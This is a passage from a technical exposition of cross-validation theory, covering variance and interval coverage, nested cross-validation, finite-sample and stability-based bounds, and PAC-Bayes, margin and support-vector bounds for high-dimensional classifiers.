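Simulations with 100,000 datasets per setting tested the theory. Across 51 combinations of loss, sample size and splitting method, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted variance. With 250 cases, the variance of both the squared error and the Brier score fell at each step from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out, but the area under the ROC curve varied less with five folds than with ten. Computing this area means comparing pairs of cases, and ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares only pairs in the same fold, so smaller folds leave out more pairs. None of the simulations used the share of misclassified cases as the loss.

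### When leave-one-out really is highly variable

The condition on sampling variance can fail badly for that share. One example is the earlier procedure that always predicts the more common training label, applied to 200 coin-flip labels. Leave-one-out gives an error of 1.00 whenever the labels are tied, so its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.124 over all samples, compared with only about 0.05 for five-fold cross-validation. The usual formula gives 0.035 for both.

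This procedure breaks the theory's assumptions because a single case can reverse all of its predictions. The common warning about leave-one-out is sound only for unstable procedures like this one, and the reason is their instability rather than the overlap between training sets. A linear classifier with two informative features and 200 cases is usually much more stable, so k has little effect on the variance, and bias and computing time are better grounds for choosing k.

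### Which target does the interval cover?

A confidence interval requires both a variance and an estimate that is approximately normally distributed around some target. Central limit theorems establish this normality for large samples, but the theorems for cross-validation use different targets. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) considers both the average error at the smaller training size and R̄, the mean error of the k rules that cross-validation tested.

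Austern and Zhou's 2020 theorem concerns the average error. The limiting variance is (V + T + 2C)/n, because a different sample would have produced different rules. The theorem allows the number of folds to grow with n. Its stability conditions limit how much the loss on a new case and the rule's expected loss can change when one or two training cases are replaced.

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, take R̄ as the target. R̄ changes with the rules, so the training terms drop out and the variance is V/n. The usual interval of 0.145 to 0.255 is therefore valid for the five tested rules in large samples, if the procedure is stable enough. Their theorem was also the first of its kind to cover leave-one-out.

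Their stability condition is easier to meet than Austern and Zhou's. It concerns how much the loss on a new case changes when one training case is replaced and the rule is retrained, minus the change in the rule's average loss. The mean square of this difference must shrink faster than 1/n, provided that the variance of the loss itself does not shrink.

Zero-one loss typically narrowly misses the condition with a smooth fitting method such as logistic regression. Replacing one of n cases typically moves the decision boundary by a distance proportional to 1/n, which changes the predicted label for a share of the population also proportional to 1/n. Each changed label changes the loss by 1, so the mean squared change in loss is proportional to 1/n as well. This theorem therefore does not guarantee an accurate interval, but the interval may still be accurate because the condition is sufficient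 rather than necessary.

The limiting variance is the same for both targets when T + 2C = 0. Otherwise, an interval built for R̄ can be too narrow or too wide for the average error. Neither theorem applies to R, the error of the final rule trained on all 200 cases.

### Nested cross-validation as an interval method

Bates and colleagues proposed an interval for R itself. They run cross-validation inside cross-validation and measure how far the inner estimates miss. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, set out the steps, which for five folds are:

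1. Set fold j aside and run four-fold cross-validation on the other 160 cases. Call the estimate Eⱼ.
2. Train a rule on all 160 cases and test it on the 40 cases in fold j. Call its observed error eⱼ and its true error Rⱼ.
3. Compute (Eⱼ − eⱼ)² and subtract an estimate of the sampling variance of eⱼ.
4. Average the result over the five folds, then repeat everything with new random folds and average again.

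The subtraction in the third step works because fold j played no part in either Eⱼ or the rule. Given the other 160 cases, eⱼ is equal to Rⱼ on average, so the cross term vanishes when we expand the square:

mean of (Eⱼ − Rⱼ)² = mean of (Eⱼ − eⱼ)² − mean of (eⱼ − Rⱼ)².

The left-hand side is the mean squared error of cross-validation as an estimate of one rule's error. We cannot observe Rⱼ, but we can estimate both terms on the right. If (Eⱼ − eⱼ)² averages 0.0055 and the sampling variance of eⱼ averages 0.0040, the estimated mean squared error is 0.0055 − 0.0040 = 0.0015, and its square root is 0.039. The interval is centered on the average of the inner estimates, corrected for the bias from smaller training sets, and extends 1.96 × 0.039 = 0.076 on either side.

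A single fold gives a very noisy difference, which can even be negative, so Bates and colleagues suggest 200 repetitions. Each repetition takes k(k + 1)/2 training runs, one with each fold left out and one with each pair of folds left out. The 200 repetitions therefore take 3,000 runs with five folds and 11,000 with ten. Cao and Stringer reduce this to one run for ridge regression and similar methods, but their shortcut works only for squared error, not for counts of mislabelled cases.

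### How often do the intervals contain the truth?

In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the usual intervals missed the true error two to three times as often as they should have. The largest test on real data is in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), an audit of evaluation mistakes across 2,047 public datasets. One experiment measured the coverage of five-fold cross-validation intervals for the area under the ROC curve. Each interval was the mean of the five fold scores plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √5.

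Roth cross-validated on half of each dataset's rows and treated the area measured on the other half as the true value. Nominal 95 per cent intervals contained that value about 55 per cent of the time across the 1,833 datasets on which all three procedures ran successfully. Coverage was almost the same for logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the t-distribution value for five scores, raised coverage to 70 per cent.

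Roth then compared six methods on 1,761 datasets, this time with three repetitions of five-fold cross-validation:

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fold standard error with 1.96 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Fold standard error with the t value | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| The same correction with another t value | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Bootstrap of the whole procedure | 66.9% | 22.4% |
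| Fold standard deviation, not divided by √5 | 87.4% | 86.5% |

Roth attributes the shortfall to the training cases that the folds share, and recommends the widest interval, in the last row. But correlation between folds probably explains only part of the shortfall. Even if the five scores were independent and normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of their mean would have a coverage of only 88 per cent, because five scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

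The reserved half is also a sample, with as many rows as the half used for cross-validation, so its measured area is probably about as uncertain as the cross-validation estimate. If the two are equally uncertain and the folds are independent, coverage falls to 76 per cent with a multiplier of 1.96 and to 88 per cent with the t value. So roughly half of the gap between 95 and 55 per cent could arise without any correlation between folds. Bias from the smaller training sets may explain some of the rest, since the margin is narrow in a large dataset and even a slight bias can exceed it.

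An interval that contained the true area 95 per cent of the time would contain the area measured on the reserved half only about 83 per cent of the time. The 87 per cent in the last row may therefore mean that the widest interval is already wide enough, which affects the recommendation. The audit is good evidence that the common fold-based interval is too narrow, but not that it contains the true area only 55 per cent of the time.

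Duplicate rows probably explain the bootstrap's result for decision trees. The method draws rows with replacement and reruns cross-validation on each new sample. With five folds, about 55 per cent of held-out rows have an identical copy in the training set. A decision tree can memorise those copies, so the scores come out too high.

Pan and colleagues calculated intervals for the error of a single rule tested on held-out cases, and had a much more precise measure of the true error to compare them with. Using bicycle-rental data, they developed each model on 300 records and measured its true error on the remaining 17,079. Over 299 repetitions, nominal 95 per cent intervals covered the true error 93 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on how many of the 300 records they used for training.

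### Comparing two learning procedures

The natural way to compare two procedures is to use the same folds for both and analyse the difference in loss case by case. Suppose the first makes 42 errors on the 200 cases and the second makes 38, and they disagree on ten cases, of which the first gets seven wrong and the second three. The difference in error rate is 0.02. Treating the cases as independent gives this difference a standard error of 0.016, whereas two separate samples of 200 would give about 0.04. The paired standard error is smaller because pairing removes the variation that the procedures share.

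However, the interval is less reliable for the difference in error between two procedures. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem applies to these differences as well, so their variance has no universally unbiased estimator either. The central limit theorem for R̄ holds here only if the instability of the difference is small relative to its variance, which can be tiny when the two procedures are similar.

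Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, prove that two procedures can each be stable while their comparison is not. Their measure is

relative instability = n × (mean squared change in the loss when one training case is replaced) / (variance of the loss),

where both parts ignore changes in the rule's average loss. The central limit theorem requires this ratio to tend to zero.

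One example is soft-thresholding in linear regression, which moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to exactly zero if its absolute value is smaller than that amount. The setting is as favourable as possible: the true relationship is linear, the features are independent and normal, and the noise is normal. For one such procedure, the variance of the loss converges to a positive constant and the mean squared change shrinks like 1/n², so the ratio shrinks like 1/n and cross-validation intervals are valid.

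When two versions have slightly different thresholds, their coefficients differ by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the variance of the difference in loss shrinks like 1/n². A feature with no real effect may have a coefficient close to the thresholds, and replacing one case can then push it across one of them. This happens with probability about 1/√n and changes the gap between the two fits by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the mean squared change is about 1/n² × 1/√n. Multiplying this by n and dividing by the variance of about 1/n² gives a ratio that grows like √n.

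The same result holds for the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. In simulations, intervals for a single lasso fit had accurate coverage, but intervals for the difference between two lasso fits with slightly different penalties had coverage far below the nominal level. More data does not fix this, because the relative instability grows with the sample size. The proofs show that checking each procedure separately is not enough to justify an interval for the difference. They concern squared error in regression, so they do not show how often comparisons of classifiers fail.

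## What can be guaranteed from cross-validation in a finite sample?

The intervals in the previous section hold only approximately or in large samples. The capacity bound holds at any sample size, and for the running example it gave R ≤ 0.486 with 95 per cent confidence. Cross-validation also has finite-sample guarantees, the simplest of which has a narrower margin than the capacity bound and requires no assumptions about the learning procedure. However, it applies only to the rules tested during cross-validation, not to the one people go on to use.

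### Every fold is a held-out test

In five-fold cross-validation, the rule that labels fold j depends only on the 160 cases outside that fold. Given those cases, the rule errs on each of the 40 held-out cases independently with probability Rⱼ. By Hoeffding's inequality, Rⱼ exceeds the observed error eⱼ by more than 0.194 with probability at most 0.05.

We want a bound on R̄, the mean of R₁ to R₅. The union bound provides one if we allow each fold a failure probability of 0.01, which raises the margin to 0.240. Gorriz gets a smaller margin from Hölder's inequality. Let Dⱼ = Rⱼ − eⱼ be the gap in fold j, which contains m = n/k cases. Hoeffding's proof uses the fact that, for every λ > 0,

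E[ exp(λDⱼ) ] ≤ exp(λ²/(8m)).

If the folds were independent, we could multiply these limits together, and the margin would shrink to 0.087, as for 200 independent cases. But each fold helps to train the rules for the others. Hölder's inequality doesn't need independence. For any positive random quantities A₁, …, Aₖ,

E[ (A₁ × … × Aₖ)^(1/k) ] ≤ ( E[A₁] × … × E[Aₖ] )^(1/k).

With Aⱼ = exp(λDⱼ), the left side becomes E[ exp(λ(R̄ − estimate)) ]. The right side is at most exp(λ²/(8m)), the same limit as for a single fold. The rest of Hoeffding's proof is unchanged, so with probability at least 1 − delta,

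R̄ ≤ cross-validation estimate + √( k ln(1/delta) / (2n) ).

The margin is the same as for a single fold of n/k cases. If five-fold cross-validation finds 40 errors in 200 predictions, then R̄ ≤ 0.394, compared with 0.486 from Vapnik's form for a training error of 0.20. The cross-validation margin doesn't depend on the number of features, so with ten features it stays at 0.194, while the capacity correction rises to 0.499.

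| Folds | Cases per fold | Margin for 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.194 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.274 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.387 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.224 |

With 11 or more folds, Vapnik's correction of 0.286 is smaller than the cross-validation margin. Two folds give the smallest margin, but the bound then applies to rules trained on only 100 cases.

The exact binomial bound can be slightly tighter than the one from Hölder's inequality. If there are eight errors in each fold, each fold's exact bound is 0.385 at a failure probability of 0.01. All five bounds hold together with 95 per cent confidence, so R̄ ≤ 0.385.

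### Which rule does the guarantee cover?

None of these tests evaluated the final rule, which was trained on all 200 cases. It is usually a little better than the five tested rules, but this is not guaranteed in a particular sample.

In 1999 Blum, Kalai and Langford suggested a way round the problem, which is to replace the final rule with one of the k tested rules, drawn at random. If we draw again for every new case, the probability of an error is exactly R̄. Their main result, as Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári summarise it, is that the cross-validation estimate is at least as concentrated around R̄ as the estimate from one held-out fold is around the error of its own rule. This is because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, and the same is true of higher even powers. For rules with an error of 0.20, the typical gap in a fold of 40 is 0.063, so the typical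 gap for five-fold cross-validation is no larger than that.

This result doesn't tell us how much better than one fold cross-validation is. Kale and colleagues gave an answer in 2011 for its variance:

variance of the k-fold estimate ≤ V/k + (1 − 1/k) × β × √(V/2),

where V is the variance of the estimate from one fold and β is the root-mean-square change in the loss after replacing one training case. In the example V is 0.004. If replacing a case changes the predicted label of one new case in 10,000, β is 0.01 and the standard deviation is at most 0.034. If it changes one in 200, β is 0.071 and the limit is 0.058, hardly better than a single fold.

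The k rules can also be combined into one. Cornec (2018), in *Estimating Subagging by cross-validation*, proves a bound with the same margin for a predictor that averages the k rules. The proof needs a convex loss, for which the loss of an average is at most the average loss. Zero-one loss lacks this property. A majority vote of five rules errs only when at least three of them err, so its error can be as high as 5/3 of R̄. A bound of 0.394 on R̄ therefore guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 0.657.

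People who want to keep the final rule can compare it with the tested rules on new unlabelled cases. R is at most R̄ plus the average probability that the final rule and a tested rule disagree. Suppose they disagree on 2 per cent of 10,000 unlabelled cases. Splitting the 5 per cent failure probability equally between the estimates of R̄ and the disagreement rate gives R ≤ 0.415 + 0.034 = 0.449. This is still below the capacity bound, but the comparison requires many unlabelled cases from the same population.

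### Why leave-one-out has no such guarantee

For leave-one-out, each fold has one case and the margin is 1.22 at any sample size. Cornec correctly points out that the bound on the probability of a large gap is always below 1, but the bound is of no use here because it only guarantees that the probability of R̄ exceeding the leave-one-out estimate by 0.5 is at most 0.61.

A better proof would not help without an assumption about the procedure. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and a procedure ignores the features and counts the +1 labels in its training set. Its rule predicts +1 if the count is odd and −1 if it is even. If the full sample has an even number of +1 labels, leaving out a +1 case makes the count odd, so the rule correctly predicts +1. Leaving out a −1 case keeps the count even, so it correctly predicts −1. In half of all samples, leave-one-out therefore gives an estimated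 error of zero, although every rule it tests has a true error of 0.5. So a 95 per cent bound for leave-one-out that covers every procedure must have a margin of at least 0.5, however large the sample.

### Stability

This procedure is as unstable as possible, because changing one label reverses all its predictions. A guarantee for leave-one-out has to exclude such procedures, and a k-fold guarantee for the final rule has to limit how much that rule differs from the tested ones. Several definitions of stability serve these purposes:

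| Definition | What changes little after removing one training case |
|---|---|
| Error stability | The rule's out-of-sample error |
| Hypothesis stability | The loss on a new case, on average over samples and new cases |
| L_q stability | The same loss, measured by the average q-th power of the change |
| Uniform stability | The loss on every possible new case, for every possible sample |

Error stability is the weakest condition, since a rule can change many of its predictions while its error rate stays the same. Kearns and Ron showed in 1999 that minimising training error over a class with finite VC dimension is error stable. They used this to prove "sanity-check bounds", which guarantee that the leave-one-out estimate of R is not much worse than the training error.

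If the procedure returns the rule with the fewest training errors in the class, the cross-validation estimate is never below the training error, whatever the number of folds. This is the direction that matters for an upper bound. The rule trained on the full sample makes T errors, of which tⱼ are in fold j. It makes T − tⱼ errors outside the fold, so the rule trained without fold j makes at most that many there. But no rule in the class makes fewer than T errors in total, so the rule trained without fold j must make at least tⱼ errors in fold j. Summing over the folds gives at least T cross-validation errors.

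For such a procedure, any capacity bound remains valid when the cross-validation estimate replaces the training error. In the running example, this gives R ≤ cross-validation estimate + 0.286. The new bound applies to the final rule and holds for leave-one-out, but it can't be tighter than the bound based on the training error. Logistic regression and support vector machines minimise other losses, so the argument doesn't apply to their error counts.

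It is harder to show that the leave-one-out estimate is rarely far above R. The estimate is close to R on average and seldom falls far below it, so it can't often be far above R either. Applying Markov's inequality gives a margin proportional to 1/delta, which is a factor of 20 at delta = 0.05.

*Cross-validation for Extreme Value Analysis* (Aghbalou, Bertail and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that sanity-check bounds do not prove that cross-validation is better than a single held-out set or the training error. It describes a general proof as an open problem, although results exist for the variance and for particular settings.

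### Procedures with a stability constant

Uniform stability gives a guarantee for the final rule. Suppose that removing one of n training cases changes the loss on any new case by at most C/n, and that the loss never exceeds L in absolute value. Aghbalou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta,

|cross-validation estimate − R| ≤ C ln(k/(k − 1)) + (4C + 2L) √( ln(2/delta) / (2n) ),

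where R is now the expected loss of the final rule. The first term limits the effect of the smaller training sets. Going from 200 cases to 160 changes the loss by at most C/200 + C/199 + … + C/161, which is about C ln(5/4). The second term limits the effect of chance and shrinks as n grows.

Zero-one loss can't satisfy the condition with a small constant, as we saw for the corrected estimate. Among linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression satisfy it with some constant C for their own smoother losses if they include a squared penalty on the weights. A support vector machine minimises the average hinge loss plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. If every case's feature vector has length at most M, C is about M²/λ. This requires a penalty on the intercept too, for example by treating it as the weight of a constant feature. Without a penalty, logistic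 regression has no finite solution when a line separates the labels, so it has no such constant. Aghbalou and colleagues also leave the lasso, nearest neighbours and AdaBoost for future work.

Even a very strong penalty doesn't produce a useful bound for the running example. With M = 1, λ = 1 and labels coded as +1 and −1, the weight vector is half the average of label times features. No score can exceed 0.5 in absolute value, so every hinge loss is between 0.5 and 1.5. With C = 1 and L = 1.5, the margin for five folds is 0.223 + 0.672 = 0.895. The hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the guarantee also bounds the error rate, but the bound is at least 0.5 + 0.895 = 1.395, whatever the data. With λ = 0.1 the hinge loss can be lower, but C rises to 10.

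L_q stability suits error counts better because it averages over the population. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári use it for k-fold cross-validation, assuming that the changes in error have well-behaved higher moments, but their constants are large. One part of their margin limits how far the estimate lies from its expected value. At delta = 0.05, this part is at least 10.6 × √k × β, where β is the fourth root of the average fourth power of a difference in error rate. For five folds and 200 cases, the difference is between rules trained on 160 and on 120 cases, both tested on the same 40 new cases. To bring this part below 0.194, β must be below about 0.008. One extra error in 40 changes the error rate by 0.025, so the two rules would have to make the same number of errors about 99 per cent of the time.

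### A stable procedure on which k-fold is wrong

The guarantee for uniformly stable procedures includes a term, C ln(k/(k − 1)), that doesn't shrink as n grows. Aghbalou and colleagues showed that this is not just a weakness of their proof. Their counterexample is the penalised regression mentioned earlier, where the five-fold estimate is off by about 0.4.

The regression has one feature and no intercept, and its penalty weakens as the training set grows. With this penalty, each additional case lowers the loss on every possible new case, by at most 2/n, which is small enough for uniform stability. But the 40 cases in a fold together lower the loss by up to 2 ln(5/4) = 0.446, and each of the five tested rules is trained without one fold. A similar construction for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using one case at a time, gives an error of at least (1/3) ln(5/4), or 0.074.

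A loss that falls by about 2/n with each new case falls by roughly 2 ln n in total, so it can't keep falling this way without becoming negative. The theorem therefore holds only while n is at most exp(M), where M is now the largest possible loss. With 200 cases, the loss must be able to reach 5.3. In any one problem, if the average error settles to a limit as n grows, rules trained on four fifths of the cases approach the same limit and the bias disappears. The counterexample shows that no single bound that vanishes as n grows can hold for all stable procedures and populations when the range of the loss may grow with ln n. In the counterexample, the estimate is also too high, which is harmless when the goal is an upper bound on R.

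Aghbalou and colleagues recommend Burman's corrected estimate instead. The correction subtracts the tested rules' average training error from their average held-out error. Both averages estimate R̄, so R̄ cancels. What remains are three gaps between observed and true errors, and stability makes each of them shrink. With probability at least 1 − delta,

|corrected estimate − R| ≤ 6C/n + 3(4C + 2L) √( ln(6/delta) / (2n) ).

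This margin tends to zero as the number of cases grows, but in small samples it is much wider than the margin for the ordinary five-fold estimate. For C = 1 and L = 1, it is 2.0 with 200 cases, compared with 0.80, and it becomes narrower only above about 7,800 cases.

### K-fold Cross Upper Bounding Validation

In 2024 Gorriz and colleagues proposed K-fold Cross Upper Bounding Validation, a test for small brain-imaging studies that combines the two approaches. They add a penalty to the cross-validated error and conclude that there is an effect if the total is at most 0.5, the error rate of guessing.

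The penalty comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound covers a rule drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and its penalty grows with the divergence D of this distribution from one fixed beforehand. For a linear classifier, D is half the squared length of the weight vector, or less if the method also drops weights at random. The bound, which follows work by McAllester, is

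R ≤ ( 2λ/(2λ − 1) ) × ( error + λ(D + ln(1/η))/n ), for a constant λ above 1/2,

where η is the allowed probability of failure. Gorriz and colleagues choose the λ that gives the lowest value. Let A = (D + ln(1/η))/n. The lowest value is then

error + A + √( A² + 2A × error ),

and it is no higher than 0.5 exactly when the error is no higher than 0.5 − √A.

They use η as both the threshold for the worst-case error and the probability that the worst-case bound fails, and set it to 0.5. The bound therefore has to hold in only half of all samples. If the features carry no information, the theorem allows the method to declare an effect in up to half of all studies.

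The actual rate can be much lower because the inequality is loose. With 200 cases and D close to zero, a cross-validated error of 0.441 or less counts as an effect. Guessing each of the 200 cases by an independent coin flip would produce 88 or fewer errors about 5 per cent of the time. With D = 2, the cut-off is 0.384. Lowering the failure probability to 0.05 while keeping the threshold at 0.5 would lower the cut-offs to 0.378 and 0.342.

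The theorem doesn't fully justify the method even at η = 0.5. The proof applies Markov's inequality for one value of λ, but the method chooses λ after seeing the data. In the 2026 paper, Gorriz warns against doing this without a correction. One remedy is to fix ten values of λ in advance and replace ln(1/η) with ln(10/η).

The theorem also concerns the training error of randomly drawn rules, whereas the method uses the cross-validated error of ordinary support vector machines. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but divides D by four, which reduces the penalty. In the theorem, halving the weights also raises the error of the drawn rules, because random noise then affects them more. The cross-validated error doesn't change, so the method's penalty shrinks with no rise in error to offset it.

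We can safely use a cross-validated error in a capacity bound when the procedure minimises training errors, because the cross-validated error is then never below the training error. That reasoning doesn't apply here because a support vector machine doesn't minimise the number of errors, and the noise in the weights can push the drawn rules' training error above the cross-validated error. So the method has no proved false-alarm rate, and the case for it depends on simulations.

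### The effective number of folds

Gorriz's 2026 generalisation starts from any function γ that satisfies E[ exp(λ(R − error)) ] ≤ exp(γ(λ)). Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

R ≤ error + ( γ(λ) + ln(1/delta) )/λ.

Setting γ(λ) = λ²/(8n) and choosing the best λ gives Hoeffding's margin. Other choices of γ account for the variance of the loss or for dependence between folds, and the left side is then R̄.

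In the simplest model of dependence, every pair of gaps Dⱼ has the same correlation ρ. The margin is then that of a single fold divided by the square root of

effective number of folds = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The paper's abstract has k² in the numerator, which is a misprint, since it would turn five independent folds into 25. The derivation and the conclusion have k. For five folds and 200 cases, the formula gives:

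| Correlation ρ | Effective number of folds | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.087 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.194 |

Hölder's inequality gives the last row, so it amounts to assuming that all the folds are wrong together.

The effective number can mislead when we compare different values of k for the same sample, because a larger k also makes each fold smaller. With this effect included, the margin for 200 cases is 0.087 × √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which would grow with k if ρ stayed the same. In practice ρ may fall as the folds shrink, because each gap then contains more noise specific to its fold.

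Overlap between training sets doesn't by itself make ρ large, although Gorriz attributes the loss of effective folds to it. The theorem by Bayle and colleagues shows that, for sufficiently stable procedures, the estimate has the same variance around R̄ in large samples as it would if the folds were independent. The effective number of folds then approaches k, however much the training sets overlap.

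We can't tell from a single run of cross-validation which row of the table applies. The correlation is between the gaps Rⱼ − eⱼ, and we observe eⱼ but not Rⱼ. Even if we knew every Rⱼ, one run would give only one gap per fold, and estimating the correlation requires repeated observations. Gorriz warns that the correlation between fold accuracies is a different quantity, and cites Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that one run allows no unbiased estimate of the variance.

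Gorriz also describes a safe way to estimate the dependence from independent repetitions of the whole experiment, and calls it a proof of principle. This method adds √( 2 ln(2k²/η) / B ) to the variance term in the margin, where B is the number of repetitions and η is the probability that the estimate of the dependence fails. With five folds of 40 cases and the 5 per cent failure probability split equally, it needs roughly a million repetitions to bring the margin below 0.194. Each repetition requires a new sample of 200 cases and the true errors of its five rules, whereas Hölder's inequality gives 0.194 from the original sample alone.

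## What happens with more features than cases?

The running example had only two features, but a study of gene activity may record thousands on a few hundred patients. Suppose each of the 200 cases has 1,000 features, with delta still at 0.05. Training error then gives no information about R, and the capacity bounds based on dimension are too loose to be useful.

### Zero training error on any labels

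A linear rule gives case i the score w·xᵢ + b. Let sᵢ be that case's label, +1 or −1. Some rule reproduces all the labels if we can solve the n equations w·xᵢ + b = sᵢ, which have d + 1 unknowns. When d is at least n − 1 and the points xᵢ are in general position, the equations are linearly independent, so they have a solution for every choice of labels.

With 199 or more continuous features, a linear classifier can fit 200 cases labeled by coin flips without error. Vapnik's later form of the bound adds a correction of 1.19 to this training error of zero. The resulting bound of 1.19 is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

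Large neural networks behave the same way. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites experiments from 2017 in which Zhang and colleagues found that such networks can memorise uniformly random labels. Yet the same networks predict new cases well after training on real labels. A useful bound must therefore differ between real and random labels, even though the class of rules is the same. Several bounds replace the dimension with another measure for this purpose.

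### Margins

The margin of a case is its signed distance from the boundary, positive if the rule labels the case correctly. The penalty of a bound is the amount it adds to the observed error. The intercept is treated as the weight of a constant feature, w is scaled to length 1, and the features are scaled so that no case's feature vector is longer than 1. A support vector machine that separates the training cases makes their smallest margin as large as possible.

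Requiring a large margin limits capacity, whatever the number of features. Suppose linear rules with |w| ≤ 1 can label m points, each with |xᵢ| ≤ 1, in every possible way with a margin of at least γ. Then for any labels sᵢ = ±1, some w satisfies sᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these inequalities gives mγ ≤ w·Σsᵢxᵢ, which is at most the length of Σsᵢxᵢ. If fair coin flips choose the labels, the squared length of that sum averages Σ|xᵢ|², which is at most m. So for at least one labelling the length is at most √m, which gives mγ ≤ √m and m ≤ 1/γ². With γ = 0.5, m is at most 4.

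A margin γ measured on the training cases does not justify using 1/γ² as the VC dimension. For γ = 0.5 and 200 cases, this substitution would give a penalty of 0.366 in Vapnik's later form, but the theorem applies only to a class fixed before anyone sees the data, and the training cases determine which rules have a margin of 0.5 on them. The learned rule also has to label new cases that fall closer to the boundary than γ, and as a class of rules for all points, linear classifiers still have h = 1,001.

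Margin theorems deal with this by counting every training case with a margin of at most γ as an error, even if the rule labels it correctly, and by holding for all γ at once. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds for linear classifiers in 1999. The latest is by Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*. If L is the share of training cases with a margin of at most γ, then with probability at least 1 − delta

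R ≤ L + c × [ √( L × ( ln(e/L)/(γ²n) + ln(e/delta)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/delta)/n ],

for every γ between 1/√n and 1. A lower bound from *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020) has the same form, so only the constant c can still improve. Unfortunately the theorem doesn't give its value. With 200 cases, all with margins above 0.5, the bracket is 0.118, so the bound is below one half only if c is below about 4.2.

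The lower limit of 1/√n on γ is the margin that every labelling allows on all the cases when the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. For 200 feature vectors, this is 1/√200, or 0.071. Data with many unrelated features come close to this arrangement, so a margin of about 0.07 is no evidence that the labels are related to the features.

### A PAC-Bayes bound that ignores the number of features

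Langford gives a PAC-Bayes bound for linear classifiers with every constant specified. Like the PAC-Bayes bound in the previous section, it concerns rules drawn at random. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a starting distribution in which every weight is an independent standard normal draw. All directions are then equally likely.
2. After training, shift this distribution a distance μ in the direction of the learned w. The divergence between the two distributions is μ²/2 for any number of features, because they differ only along one direction.
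3. For each training case, compute the normalised margin g, which is the label times w·x, divided by the lengths of w and x. A rule drawn from the shifted distribution mislabels the case with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μg. Let a be the average of these probabilities over the training cases.
4. Find the q above a that solves

a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)) = ( μ²/2 + ln((n + 1)/delta) )/n.

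With probability at least 1 − delta, the drawn rules have an average out-of-sample error of at most q. This holds for every μ at once, so we can choose the μ that gives the lowest q. Whenever the learned rule mislabels a case, g is zero or negative, so a drawn rule mislabels that case with probability at least one half. The learned rule's out-of-sample error R is therefore at most twice the drawn rules' average error, so R ≤ 2q.

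Suppose all 200 training cases have a normalised margin of 0.5. With μ = 5, the drawn rules mislabel 0.6 per cent of them on average. The right-hand side is (12.5 + 8.3)/200 = 0.104, which gives q = 0.121 and R ≤ 0.243. The bound would be the same with a million features. Smaller margins give weaker bounds:

| Normalised margin of every case | Best μ, roughly | Bound for drawn rules | Bound on R |
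|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.121 | 0.243 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.205 | 0.410 |
| 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 0.071 | 5 | 0.588 | vacuous |

The last row uses the margin that random labels allow when the feature vectors are at right angles. The bound for drawn rules in that row is above one half, as it must be. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) gives a later form of the bound that replaces ln((n + 1)/delta) with ln(2√n/delta). This lowers the bound on R in the first row from 0.243 to about 0.22.

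Such a bound is small when the starting distribution already favours good rules. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds the best possible guarantee depends only on how training errors are distributed among rules drawn from the starting distribution. In the example, the divergence can be 12.5 only if at least about one in 1.5 million random directions mislabels 6 per cent or fewer of the training cases. If coin flips had decided the labels, the average share of such directions would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴².

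When good rules are too rare, researchers often use part of the sample to learn a better starting distribution and apply the bound to the rest. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the result is usually close to that of training on the first part and testing on the second. The PAC-Bayes bound then adds little to an ordinary held-out test.

### Counting support vectors

The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on its support vectors, which are the cases that lie on the edge of the margin or on the wrong side of that edge. If we remove any other case and retrain, we get the same rule, and it labels the removed case correctly. Leave-one-out therefore finds no more errors than there are support vectors. Because leave-one-out is unbiased for training sets of n − 1 cases, Vapnik obtained

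average error after training on n − 1 cases ≤ expected number of support vectors / n.

If 10 of the 200 cases are support vectors on average, the average error is at most 0.05. The bound holds for averages over samples, so finding 10 support vectors in one sample doesn't guarantee that R is at most 0.05.

Langford's sample compression bound gives a guarantee for a single sample. It treats the cases that are not support vectors as a test set and pays for the fact that training chose which cases those were. If there are s support vectors and the rule labels all the other cases correctly, the bound is the u that solves

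(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ˢ = delta / ( n × C(n, s) ).

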